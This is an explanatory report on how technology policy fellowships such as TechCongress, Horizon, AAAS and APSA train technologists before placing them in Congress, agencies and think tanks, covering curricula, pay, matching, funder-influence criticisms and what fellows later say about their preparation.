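# Policy training for technical fellows before they enter government

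## What are these fellowships, and why do they train people before placing them?

Technology policy fellowships place engineers, scientists and other technologists in the United States Congress, federal agencies or think tanks (research institutes that advise on policy from outside government), usually for about a year. An organisation outside government runs each fellowship. It chooses the fellows, teaches them how policy work is done, helps them find a host office and in most cases pays them. The host office decides what the fellow does.

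The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, provides its fellows' salary and benefits, while the host fully supervises and directs their work, according to its call for 2027 fellows, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress, pays its fellows a stipend, and they report to a senior staffer in the host office, such as a legislative director, according to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

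Between selection and their first day in the office, fellows go through training and matching. Pre-placement training, which the programmes also call orientation or a bootcamp, covers how government works and the documents that policy staff write. During matching, fellows and possible hosts interview each other and agree on a placement. TechCongress gives three weeks to each stage at the start of the fellowship, according to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*. Horizon's fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, and can keep their old jobs while they do. They look for a host in April and May and typically start in the summer.

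### Where the fellows work

Fellows in Congress can work in a personal office or for a committee. A personal office is the staff of one senator or representative, and it works on whatever that member has to vote on or cares about. A committee writes bills and holds hearings on a set of subjects, called its jurisdiction, and its staff specialise in those subjects. Irwin explained in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign…* (2026) that technical knowledge mostly starts with committee staff, who brief the committee's members, and that each member's personal staff then interpret the briefing and fit it to the member's priorities. The party in power hires most of the committee staff, so a fellow on a committee joins either the majority's or the minority's team. Some committees have no authority to send bills to the floor, including the House select committee on China, which has a group of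 technology staffers.

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists fifteen fellows placed for 2026, ten in personal offices and five on House committees. The range of subjects a fellow covers can differ widely between the two. One fellow, on the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, works on export controls and semiconductors. Another, in the personal office of Representative Matt Van Epps of Tennessee, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, natural resources, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

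Executive agencies carry out laws and presidential orders, so their work leans towards guidance, assessments and implementation. TechCongress's *AI Security Fellowship*, a 2024 program that no longer takes applications, offered a year with the leadership of an agency such as the Department of State, Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, working on tasks arising from the 2023 executive order on AI. Fellows could start only after a federal background check. Horizon currently places fellows in agencies and also in think tanks, which TechCongress's main fellowship does not use. Horizon's junior fellows may go only to think tanks. Zwetsloot said a more senior fellow can spend one year at a think tank and another in Congress or an agency, in either order.

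### History

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest programme of this kind. It sent seven fellows to congressional offices in 1973 and now works with federal agencies, congressional offices and about 30 scientific societies. Its fellows serve yearlong assignments.

Travis Moore founded TechCongress in 2015 after six years on the staff of Representative Henry Waxman of California, the last two as legislative director. He had felt "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up" (quoted in *Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bridging Technology and Policy One Fellow at a Time* (2015) reported the launch and said Moore hoped to build "an ecosystem of translators" between the technology world and government. Moore recalled in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* (2021) that the first class started at the beginning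 of 2016.

Horizon began as a trial. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit from which to run a fellowship, so Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation whose AI priorities some experts dispute, agreed to incubate one for Zwetsloot to run. Open Philanthropy announced an inaugural class of 15 fellows in AI and biosecurity policy, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it provided almost $3 million in support for that 2022 class. After one cycle, the programme became a separate organisation. Its design broadly followed the older fellowships, with think tanks added as hosts.

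### Size, length and pay

AAAS is by far the largest of the three, with 281 fellows in its 2024–25 class. Horizon had placed more than 80 people since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). TechCongress has placed nearly 140 technologists since 2015, according to its programme manager, Khan (2026), in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*.

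TechCongress had 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025). Only 16 arrived for orientation in January, according to TechCongress (2026), and its list of placements has 15. The roster in TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* has 16 names, one with no office beside it, so 15 of the 16 people who began the training had a placement. TechCongress also claims that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but that claim refers to 95 fellows in all, so it predates the 2026 class.

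The terms below come from the latest calls for applications. The pay figure for TechCongress's senior fellows is from a repost by America's Future (2026). The American Physical Society's fellowship, which the University of Illinois' *Now Open* advertises, serves as the example of the older science fellowships.

| Fellowship | Usual experience | Length | Pay (annual rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, early-career | 2–6 years | 11 months | $78,000 |
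| TechCongress, senior | 8 years or more | 13 months | $100,600 |
| Horizon, junior | under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Horizon, fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months, possible second term | $130,000 |
| Horizon, senior | 12 years or more | 12 months, possible second term | $190,000 or more |
| American Physical Society, Congress | PhD, or master's and 3 years | 12 months | $88,992 |

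Horizon adds a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits, and TechCongress adds up to $425 a month towards health insurance. The lengths given for TechCongress fellowships include optional extensions. An early-career TechCongress fellow who serves only the standard term, January to October, receives about $65,000.

### The case for training first

The programmes train fellows first because they accept people without policy experience. In its call for applications, TechCongress tells those who have never worked with government, "Great! We're not looking for that." Horizon does not require policy experience either. Both could skip the training by recruiting people who already know how Washington works, but then they would miss most of the technologists they exist to bring in.

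The argument starts from a shortage of science and technology expertise in Congress. No one interviewed for an older Belfer Center report on the subject thought Congress had enough, though the report relied on interviews with people close to the problem, not a survey. Irwin's reporting from October 2026 also suggests a shortage. Apparently, no House member directly employs a staffer who works only on AI.

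Offices short of technical people may still turn down willing candidates because hiring someone with no policy experience is risky. Zwetsloot encountered this problem in 2019 while helping to hire staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University. Many candidates knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy. "It was really risky to hire those people," Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Each decision made sense for the employer, but together these decisions kept technical people out of policy altogether, and Zwetsloot found few programmes to send them to. This is one recruiter's account of one think tank, and the recruiter went on to found a fellowship, but the explanation is plausible and isn't specific to AI.

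Pre-placement training is supposed to help in three ways, which the programmes tend not to distinguish. Horizon, for instance, says in one sentence of its call that the curriculum and networking prepare fellows both to secure strong offers and to do high-quality work. The aims are worth separating because evidence that training achieves one is little evidence that it achieves the others.

Training may lower the host's risk enough that an office takes someone it would otherwise turn down, but a fellowship also lowers that risk in other ways. Horizon screens applicants with interviews, reference checks and a paid work test, and it pays the fellow's salary. The term ends by itself, so an office that chose badly does not have to dismiss anyone. An office could sensibly accept a free, vetted engineer for a year even if that engineer had learned nothing about Congress beforehand. Horizon's matching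 rate of nearly 100% therefore does not show that training reassures hosts. Showing that would require evidence of how offices choose between funded candidates with and without training.

Training before placement is meant to shorten the time fellows spend learning on the job. A permanent employee who takes six months to become useful has time to make up for it, but a fellow with a one-year term does not. TechCongress therefore wants its orientation to let fellows "hit the ground running as staffers". The relevant evidence is how soon trained fellows do useful work, compared with similar people who start untrained.

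Training also uses some of the time it is meant to save. An early-career TechCongress fellow has about 43 weeks, from January to October. Orientation and matching take six of them on the standard schedule, and in 2026 matching ran through February and March, so a fellow who matched late lost more. The office benefits from the three weeks of orientation only if they prevent more than three weeks of beginner's mistakes. Horizon largely avoids this loss of time by training fellows before the placement begins, though the training takes up their evenings and weekends.

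When speed matters most, Horizon selects for experience instead. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a fellowship for people who can contribute to executive branch offices "from day one". It welcomes former government employees and pays at least $170,000. The call contrasts these recruits with Horizon's regular fellows, who are moving into public service for the first time. Horizon evidently does not consider ten weeks of part-time lessons a full substitute for government experience.

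Training before placement helps fellows choose an office, and that choice shapes the whole fellowship. A newcomer to Washington may care about data privacy but not know which committee handles it, or how working in a member's personal office differs from working for a committee. TechCongress tells applicants that each congressional office operates "like its own small business", with its own culture and procedures, and it uses orientation to show fellows where in Congress their issues are handled. The American Political Science Association, which runs its own congressional fellowship, says in its *Fellowship FAQs* that orientation gives fellows time and guidance to decide how to focus their search.

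Placement rates don't measure whether fellows are well matched, because they count bad matches too. Better evidence would be whether fellows change their minds during training, and whether they and their supervisors later think the match was right. Luck also affects where fellows end up. Victoria Houed applied to TechCongress in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, but she landed in the office of the Speaker of the House, which was "not part of my plan at all".

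TechCongress also has a purpose separate from these aims, which is to educate its fellows. Khan describes the fellowship as essentially a master's degree in Congress, and TechCongress judges fellows' success more by what they learn than by what they produce. By that measure, a slow start is less of a loss, at least to the fellow.

### Teaching the existing staff instead

The employers in Zwetsloot's story hired policy people and taught them some AI, and others now use the same strategy deliberately. Georgetown University runs a six-week course for people who already work in Congress, which McCourt School of Public Policy's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* describes as a pilot with money from the Hewlett and Packard foundations. Participants keep their jobs, and in spring 2026 they met on Fridays from 4:30 to 7:00 p.m., according to McCourt School of Public Policy, for a total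 of fewer than 20 hours. The course covers how technology determines whether a law works once an agency has to carry it out. The National Academies' *Climate Crossroads Congressional Fellowship* is a similar program on climate science.

The McCourt School of Public Policy counts 55 participants so far, 23 in spring 2026 and 32 in a cohort it labels "Fall 2026". The label may be a mistake for "Fall 2025", since an earlier call from the school advertised sessions from October to December 2025, and its total of two cohorts would otherwise leave that one out.

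Training existing staffers has several advantages. They already know how a bill moves and whom to call, their offices take no hiring risk, and what they learn does not leave with a fellow at the end of the year. The training also reached more people in two short cohorts than TechCongress has placed in the last three years. But 20 hours cannot turn a legislative assistant into a cryptographer or a machine-learning engineer. A staffer who has taken the course may ask better questions about a technical claim, but will often still need someone else to check the answer. The two approaches seem complementary, and they already overlap, since Georgetown's participants include people from technology fellowship programmes.

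"Fellowship programs are not a long-term solution by themselves," Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, because government needs this capacity permanently and in-house, and the programmes are too small to meet the demand. In 2026, for example, TechCongress's ten fellows in personal offices worked for fewer than 2% of the 535 members of Congress. Much therefore depends on whether fellows stay in public service, either through conversion, in which the host office hires them as permanent staff, or by taking other public jobs. Zwetsloot gave this as the reason for limiting fellows' pay in 2023, when most had a base salary of $105,000, since a programme that pays too much attracts people who would never work for a government salary once the fellowship ends.

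## What do fellows learn before they start?

TechCongress's curriculum is the easiest to examine because the program published a week-by-week account of its January 2026 orientation. The account is promotional and doesn't list hours, but it names the main sessions and many of the speakers. Staff and former fellows did most of the teaching during the three-week orientation in Washington.

### TechCongress's three weeks on Congress

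The first week began with stakeholder mapping, in which fellows worked together to chart the organisations, groups and legislative bodies that deal with technology in and around Congress. Universities, civil society organisations and many others talk to legislators daily, so a new staffer needs some idea of who they are and what they want. Later sessions covered the structure of Congress, committee jurisdiction and how a bill becomes law. Fellows need the jurisdiction session early because they use it to decide where to look for a placement. They also toured Capitol Hill and took part in a LEGO race, and three former fellows closed the week with a panel about their placements.

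In the second week, fellows studied the documents that congressional staff produce. One workshop covered memos, in which a staffer summarises an issue and recommends what the member should do. It went through the standard parts of a memo and gave fellows samples to study. TechCongress does not mention fellows drafting their own memos and getting comments on them, which would probably teach them more. Fellows also learned about the letters they would handle and how to plan a committee hearing, which TechCongress counts among the most essential parts of the orientation.

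Other sessions covered the norms and hierarchies of personal offices and committees, which an engineer used to messaging the chief executive directly could easily get wrong. Two former fellows presented case studies over Zoom. B Cavello had worked on algorithmic accountability for Senator Ron Wyden, and Lacey Strahm had worked on national data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. TechCongress presents both as the fellowship "at its peak", so they are not typical. Fellows then toured the Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that does research for members and their staff. On the last day of the week, two more alumni explained a staffer's daily duties and the structure of oversight hearings, in which Congress checks what federal agencies do.

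The last few days prepared fellows for matching. They learned how to research offices and find ones that needed their expertise, which in this class ranged from defence technology to climate resilience. Orientation ended on January 29 with a launch event on Capitol Hill, to which TechCongress had invited offices interested in hosting a fellow. The offices that attended worked on subjects including export controls, national security, foreign affairs and grid resilience. Travis Moore introduced the class, and fellows then talked informally with staffers and left with leads for interviews.

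The launch event gives the training a deadline, because within three weeks of arriving a fellow has to explain to a busy staffer why the office should want them. The event also makes it hard to separate the effect of the lessons from that of the introductions.

### Horizon's ten weeks of evenings

Horizon spreads its training over more weeks than TechCongress, but the total hours are probably similar. The Horizon Institute for Public Service still advertises ten weeks of remote, part-time training. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, an older document, gives the most detailed description, setting out the plan for the 2023 class under the foundation's own name. Fellows heading for agencies and think tanks would spend about 7 to 10 hours a week on readings, online talks and interactive sessions, some of them on weekday evenings. They would also attend a remote weekend near the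 start and an in-person weekend in Washington at the end. Over ten weeks, that makes 70 to 100 hours plus the two weekends. TechCongress's three weeks come to 120 hours, including the tours and LEGO activity, if they are ordinary working weeks.

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the lessons covered how the policy world works, who its players are and how to be effective in it, with some practice in skills such as writing for policymakers. Guest speakers with long experience gave advice. The 2027 call, which Binghamton University reprinted, describes much the same training in the mechanics of the federal government, memo writing and policy analysis. At the closing weekend, fellows meet dozens of technology experts from across the policy world.

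Under the 2023 plan, staff began the matching period by talking with each fellow about which hosts might suit them, then introduced the fellow to current and former employees of those hosts. Staff also commented on writing samples and coached fellows for interviews. Once a fellow had a shortlist, staff introduced them to the hiring managers. Fellows had two months to find a host, and anyone who did not find one had to leave the programme. Horizon now reports that most fellows receive several offers.

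Horizon's congressional fellows followed a different route in 2023. They trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner that Open Philanthropy did not name, then had three weeks to find an office. In its recent calls, Horizon describes one process for all fellows. But TechCongress's photographs from January 2026 show Horizon fellows on its Capitol Hill tour and at its launch event, so some apparently still join at least part of TechCongress's programme.

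### What about the agencies?

A fellow going to a federal agency needs to know about procedures that a congressional fellow can mostly leave to others. Agencies make rules by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then issuing a final version, and a fellow who joins halfway through has to know what can still change. Agencies also plan their budgets long before they spend the money. A document usually needs approval from several offices before it leaves the agency, which officials call clearance. This is different from a security clearance, which is the government's permission for a person to see classified information. Getting a security clearance can take months and can rule out some placements.

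Horizon's calls and Open Philanthropy's longer description mention none of these as a training topic. "The mechanics of the federal government" could easily include all of them, though, and a short advertisement would not list everything fellows are taught. Open Philanthropy promised help with hosts' administrative requirements during matching, and it warned that non-citizens might not qualify for posts that involve classified information. TechCongress has less reason to teach agency procedure, since its fellows deal with agencies mainly through oversight. The public evidence is therefore much better for training in congressional work than for training in agency work.

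### The older fellowships

The AAAS and the American Political Science Association (APSA) run orientations of very different lengths. AAAS's *2025-2026 Professional Development Calendar* schedules the orientation for September 2–11, 2025 (eight working days) at the association's building in Washington. The calendar has no syllabus, but it shows that AAAS leaves some skills, such as negotiation, for workshops later in the year.

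APSA's *Congressional Fellowship Program Orientation* describes a month of full-day and half-day sessions each November. Scholars, congressional staff, journalists, policy experts and former fellows teach the sessions, and fellows hear oral arguments at the Supreme Court. The sample topics tend to be about Congress as an institution, such as polarisation, interest groups, relations with the courts and the role of the lawyers who draft bills. The list mentions the 114th Congress, which ended in January 2017, so the current sessions may differ. Congressional Research Service experts also teach APSA fellows about the legislative process for several full days, whereas TechCongress reports only a tour.

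| Programme | Length | Format | Teachers | Content | Does training precede matching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 3 weeks | In person, Washington | Staff and former fellows | Structure of Congress, jurisdiction, memos, letters, hearings, office norms | Yes |
| Horizon | About 10 weeks | Part-time and remote, with a closing weekend in Washington | Horizon and guest speakers | Federal government, memo writing, policy analysis | Yes |
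| AAAS | 8 working days | In person, Washington | Not in the calendar | Not in the calendar | Not in the calendar |
| APSA | A month, minus Thanksgiving week | In person, full and half days | Scholars, congressional staff, journalists, former fellows, Congressional Research Service | Congress, oversight, legislative process, politics | Yes, and it includes help with the search |

TechCongress's list is the most practical of the four. A political scientist might think it covers too little about why Congress behaves as it does, but an engineer who will spend a year in a congressional office probably needs to learn how to write a memo first.

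### From a technical finding to a hearing question

In this invented example, an engineer has just joined the personal office of a House member who sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee. A new bill would require AI companies to put an invisible watermark, a pattern that software can detect, in every image their systems generate. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would enforce the requirement. The engineer screenshots 200 watermarked images and saves the screenshots in a compressed format. The detection software misses the watermark in 124 of them, or 62%.

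For other engineers, this would become a report that started with the method. The member has a few minutes and wants to know what to do, so the memo starts there:

> To: the Member
>
> Re: AI image watermark bill
>
> Staff recommend supporting this bill only if the sponsor accepts one amendment. The bill requires a watermark but doesn't require it to survive ordinary editing. The office's fellow tested 200 watermarked images, and after a screenshot and a re-save, detection software missed the watermark in 124 of them. The test covered only one company's watermark, and others may do better. As written, a company could obey the law and anyone with a phone could still defeat its watermark. The amendment would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to list the edits that a watermark must survive. AI companies will probably object to the cost. Groups that campaign against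 faked images will probably support the amendment but may worry about delay. Can staff take it to the sponsor's office before the hearing?

The engineer then has to work out who can change the bill. The bill goes to Energy and Commerce because that committee has jurisdiction over the Federal Trade Commission. But NIST falls under the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and an amendment that gives NIST new work could bring in that committee and slow the bill down. The engineer could call the Science Committee's staff early, or rewrite the amendment so that the Federal Trade Commission draws up the list instead. The rewritten amendment may be technically worse, since NIST has more of the relevant expertise, but it may have a better chance of passing.

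The engineer writes the hearing question last. The first draft is "How robust is your watermark to lossy compression?" A company's witness can answer "very robust" and move on. A better version is "If I take a screenshot of an image your system made and post it online, will your software still find the watermark?" The witness has to say yes, no or "I don't know", and the member can use any of those answers. The engineer puts the test result under the question, in case the witness says yes.

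The test needed no policy training. The later steps draw on the sessions TechCongress runs on stakeholders, jurisdiction, memos and hearings. An engineer could also learn these subjects from a patient colleague, though teaching them would take up the colleague's time.

### Training without a placement, and placement without beginners

The Aspen Policy Academy runs a bootcamp without a placement. Its 2025 fellowship for scientists and technologists with little policy experience began with four weeks of full-time, in-person teaching in San Francisco, from June 3 to 27. An optional part-time project followed, running until late August. Fellows were offered a $7,500 stipend for the first part and another $5,000 for finishing the project. They could return to their old jobs afterwards, which suits people who want to influence policy without moving to Washington.

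Horizon's Career Accelerator also makes its lessons optional. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* describes four to six weeks of online modules, which take up to about five hours a week, or 30 hours in total. They cover work in Congress, agencies and think tanks, as well as networking and applying for jobs. The rest of the nine months consists mainly of mentoring, help with applications and introductions to hiring managers, but participants have to find a job themselves. They can also get advice on security clearances and ask for up to $100,000 towards expenses such as taking an unpaid policy job or moving to Washington.

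Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship keeps the placement but recruits people who already have government or policy experience.

### Do funders shape what fellows learn?

Since 2023, critics have argued that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first funder, uses the fellowship to steer Washington's thinking about AI. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. The foundation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

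The dispute began in October 2023 with Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The investigation found fellows funded with Open Philanthropy money in the offices of three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on existential danger would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which stood to gain or lose from the rules.

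Most of this criticism concerns who pays fellows and what they do at work. A narrower worry is that a funder that cares most about long-term risk could pay for training that makes long-term risk look like the main question about AI. Newcomers to policy may not know enough to notice what the training leaves out.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions and passes none on to its fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want to influence specific policy outcomes, and that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine told Politico that the foundation had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even when it was still paying fellows directly.

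The donor rule would stop a funder who wanted fellows to push a particular bill, but not one who supports Horizon because the two already agree on which technologies matter. The foundation's money for the first class covered the costs of running the programme as well as salaries, according to Open Philanthropy (2022). Its description of the 2023 fellowship called for people interested in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. Politico also found a 2022 document in which the foundation said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Even so, a programme that advertises for people with a certain interest will tend to get them, whatever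 it then teaches.

Later coverage added more about Horizon's funding than about its teaching. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's findings for Fortune's readers. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, another organisation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The article also quoted Stretton, but it used the same quotation that Politico had published two years earlier.

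By then, the criticism had changed political direction. The critics in Politico thought the network might help the big AI companies. The Examiner was more concerned with fellows who had worked on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support and some in the industry oppose. Fortune (2025) reported that in the same month David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires.

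The Examiner's article also contains some evidence in Horizon's favour. A source close to the institute said fellows hold a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. This counts against uniform indoctrination, but the source is anonymous and friendly to Horizon, and the presence of a few sceptics would not rule out a milder influence on the other fellows.

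The published curricula give little evidence of whether the training is slanted. The topics Horizon advertises are mostly procedural, such as how to format a memo, and are hard to slant. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* also lists "AI and biosecurity policy debates", which leaves more room for slant because a teacher has to decide which debates to include and which side gets the better reading. The 2027 call omits the phrase, which could reflect a change in the teaching or just a shorter advertisement. A slant would show up in the reading list, the guest speakers and the guest list for the closing weekend, but Horizon's calls include none of these. TechCongress named many of its speakers for 2026, so outsiders can look up where they worked.

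## What happens after placement, and what do fellows say about their preparation?

Once a fellow starts work under the host office's direction, the fellowship can offer only seminars, advice and introductions. AAAS runs a full calendar of such programming for each cohort, while Horizon seems to offer less.

### Support during the year

AAAS's calendar for 2025–26 starts on October 8, about four weeks after orientation, with a three-hour session on "fellowship impact plans". Each fellow must negotiate a plan and submit it within 45 days of starting work, according to *Expectations of STPF Staff*, AAAS's list of duties for staff and fellows in its Science & Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF). The deadline presumably keeps busy supervisors from putting off a conversation about what the fellow is there to do.

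Later workshops cover building a policy narrative (November), political dynamics in the current Congress (January), negotiation (two afternoons in March) and the use of scientific expertise in local policy (April). Together with the October session, these workshops total 22.5 hours. The year also includes a three-day policy forum and ends with a career summit in June. The March timing of the negotiation workshops makes sense because fellows have by then spent months trying to reach agreement with other people.

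AAAS staff also help sort out problems between fellows and hosts. They visit first-year fellows once a year, with the supervisor where possible, and survey fellows on what they are learning.

TechCongress began its ongoing programming in 2016 with a lunch for 27 technically skilled people from the administration, Congress, companies and civil society. TechCongress' *Convening Technologists* reports that many of them had never met, and that each described one project that others in the room might want to join. In March 2025, TechCongress held its first full-day summit for fellows, alumni and partners. Both events were mainly for meeting people, though the summit also had talks.

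The Horizon Institute for Public Service promises placed fellows $3,000 for professional development and a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to the 2027 call that Binghamton University reprinted. It also advertises mentorship. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023 that staff "occasionally catch up" with fellows to offer support or career guidance and help them find permanent jobs. According to the 2027 call, more than 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. This is Horizon's own figure, and it includes jobs outside the host office, so it doesn't measure how many fellows were hired by their hosts.

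### Training after the job starts

The Aspen Policy Academy also teaches technologists who already have government jobs. It launched the Rising Civic AI Leaders programme with Aspen Digital, mainly for AI specialists hired by a state or local government within the past year. The 2025 course was free and online, with a five-hour orientation in September and nine weekly two-hour sessions, plus reading and assignments.

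The organisers say they run the course because technologists struggle with government's slow timelines and detailed procedures, and may be the only people in their department with technical skills. They say some become isolated, lose motivation and leave early. Aspen Digital gives no figures for how many leave, but the explanation is plausible. Pre-placement training can't easily solve the isolation, since an engineer can learn procurement rules in advance and still have nobody to talk to once in the job. A weekly class with people in the same position might help, and participants can bring a problem from that week's work. But because the class starts after placement, they may already have made their worst beginner's mistakes by the first session.

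### The 2018 evaluation of TechCongress

The most detailed evidence on how fellows fare in their offices comes from *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation David Shorr carried out for TechCongress. Shorr interviewed ten fellows: the two from 2016, three from 2017, and five of the six then serving, all in at least their third month. Shorr also interviewed seven supervisors, four Democrats and three Republicans, who together had overseen eight of the ten fellows.

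Fellows told Shorr which tools they had used to act on an issue. The last column below compares their answers with TechCongress's published account of its January 2026 orientation, which these fellows did not attend.

| Tool | Fellows who used it (of 10) | Covered in the 2026 orientation? |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 | Yes |
| Staffing hearings | 6 | Yes |
| In-office meetings | 5 | Stakeholder mapping, but no reported session on running a meeting |
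| Roundtables | 3 | Not reported |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 | Yes |
| Bills | 2 | Yes, how a bill becomes law |
| Resolutions, amendments, commissioned studies, finding information quickly | 1 each | Partly, through a tour of the Congressional Research Service |

Letters probably come first because they are fairly easy to learn to write and can get results quickly, whereas a bill can take far longer than a fellowship. Fellows disagreed about how much letters achieve. One said letters shame their recipients into acting, while another thought an office that really cared about an issue should legislate. Memos had a low count even though the programmes stress them. This may be because Shorr asked about ways of advancing an issue, and fellows thought of memos as routine office work.

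The main gap in the training seems to be practice at questioning lobbyists and other visitors. Shorr found that when such visitors came to the office, fellows were especially useful because they could act as "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". TechCongress doesn't mention this kind of practice in its account of the 2026 orientation, though the session on a staffer's daily duties may have covered it.

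Fellows and their supervisors said that fellows could take on significant work within their first two months. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. Another filled in for a departed colleague after two months. Shorr added the condition that newcomers had to pick up cues from colleagues about what was practical. The evaluation had no comparison group, and TechCongress had selected these fellows from a pool of applicants, so their quick start is weak evidence that the training worked.

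Some of the interviews suggest that fellows learn mostly on the job. One fellow attributed 95% of his learning to "just showing up" and seeing how people worked. His colleagues were too busy to teach him deliberately, and at first he probably made extra work for them because they had to fix what he produced. Within a couple of months, his supervisor thought he was ready to take his own meetings.

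A supervisor in the same evaluation urged fellows to prepare as much as they could, either in advance or in the first month. The supervisor said that fellows who are slow to learn how a congressional office works lose time they could spend on policy. This is compatible with the fellow's account, since the supervisor counted the first month on the job as time to prepare. The fellow's story also shows that learning on the job burdens the colleagues who correct the work. It is harder to say whether a class would have spared them.

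A third account concerns attitudes more than skills. A scientist who arrived knowing nothing about policymaking thought at first that people who talked all day were only pretending to work. The scientist eventually realised that the conversations were the work, because staff were comparing competing views before advising a decision-maker. The scientist wondered how TechCongress could prepare others for this. Shorr suggested describing policymaking to scientists as a complex system that people have to reason about together. That would take ten minutes of an orientation, though a sceptical scientist might not believe it until they had sat through the meetings.

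Supervisors named other skills fellows lacked. One said fellows often could not apply a "political filter", meaning they asked whether an idea would improve policy but not whether anyone back home would notice or understand it. Another said people absorb many skills through exposure, such as following the half-sentences colleagues use. This supervisor tested candidates' response to social cues in interviews, so fellows who seem well prepared may partly have been selected for skills they already had.

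The fellows' backgrounds mattered too. One of the fellows with the most policy experience attributed their success to being "an activist more than a technologist." Shorr recommended that each class include at least one or two people with a policy background who could guide the rest. A supervisor who had also worked with AAAS fellows thought they knew less about the basics of government than TechCongress's fellows and had trouble moving beyond their research specialties. That is one person's impression, and it may reflect who applies to each programme more than what each one teaches.

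Matching was also a problem for some fellows, who ended up in dysfunctional offices, including one where colleagues competed to do something "cool that the boss gets credit for". Fellows wanted more direct advice from TechCongress about placements.

The evaluation's public findings include no rating of the orientation, which would be the most useful evidence here. Shorr's interview script included questions for fellows about whether TechCongress had helped prepare them to use these tools, and for supervisors about how to improve the orientation. The answers may be in a separate confidential report, which holds the evaluation's operational criticism. The evaluation was not meant to look for weaknesses, and the published version calls the programme's success "clearly evident", citing, among other things, two fellows whose Senate offices had hired them permanently. Those hires are a reasonable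 sign that the offices valued the fellows, but they don't show what the training contributed.

### What later fellows say

TechCongress publishes most of the later first-hand accounts on its own website, where they help recruit applicants. It is unlikely to ask a fellow who had a miserable year to write one, so complaints in these accounts deserve more weight than praise.

Crystal Grant, a geneticist who became a fellow in 2020, gives the clearest example of orientation affecting a fellow's choices. In TechCongress' *Alumni Spotlight* and the other profiles published with it, only Grant credits a particular lesson, the explanation of oversight as a tool for congressional staff. Democrats were then in the Senate minority, so Grant expected bills to fail and chose Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight office. The three bills Grant worked on were never introduced, but Grant's research into the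 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's statistics led the agency to correct its figures on the risk of death from COVID for people of colour. This supports the claim that training helps fellows choose a host, though it is one fellow's recollection.

Anna Nickelson's year with Senator Ben Ray Luján shows how much a fellow may need the lessons on memos and hearings. In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, she describes spending two to five days on the briefing memo for each committee meeting the senator planned to attend. Each memo covered the topic, the witnesses and the senator's record, and ended with questions that a witness could answer within the senator's five minutes. She does not discuss orientation, so her account shows that the programme teaches relevant skills but not how well it teaches them.

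Joel Burke, a 2022 fellow who worked in both the House and the Senate, found the other fellows and alumni most useful. Staffers regularly face questions outside their own field, and Burke called TechCongress an "incredible shortcut" to people who could help, but still advised new fellows to start building their own networks straight away.

Julie Lin moved from building hardware at Microsoft to a congressional fellowship in 2022 and was shocked to find no system for new staff. Large companies often give new employees a plan for their first 30, 60 and 90 days. In Congress, she told TechCongress, "you just get thrown in", perhaps with a checklist, and much of what people know passes by word of mouth and sometimes gets lost. Either orientation had not warned her about this or the warning had not stayed with her. A programme could collect notes from former fellows and hand them on, since a warning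 alone would not replace the missing documents.

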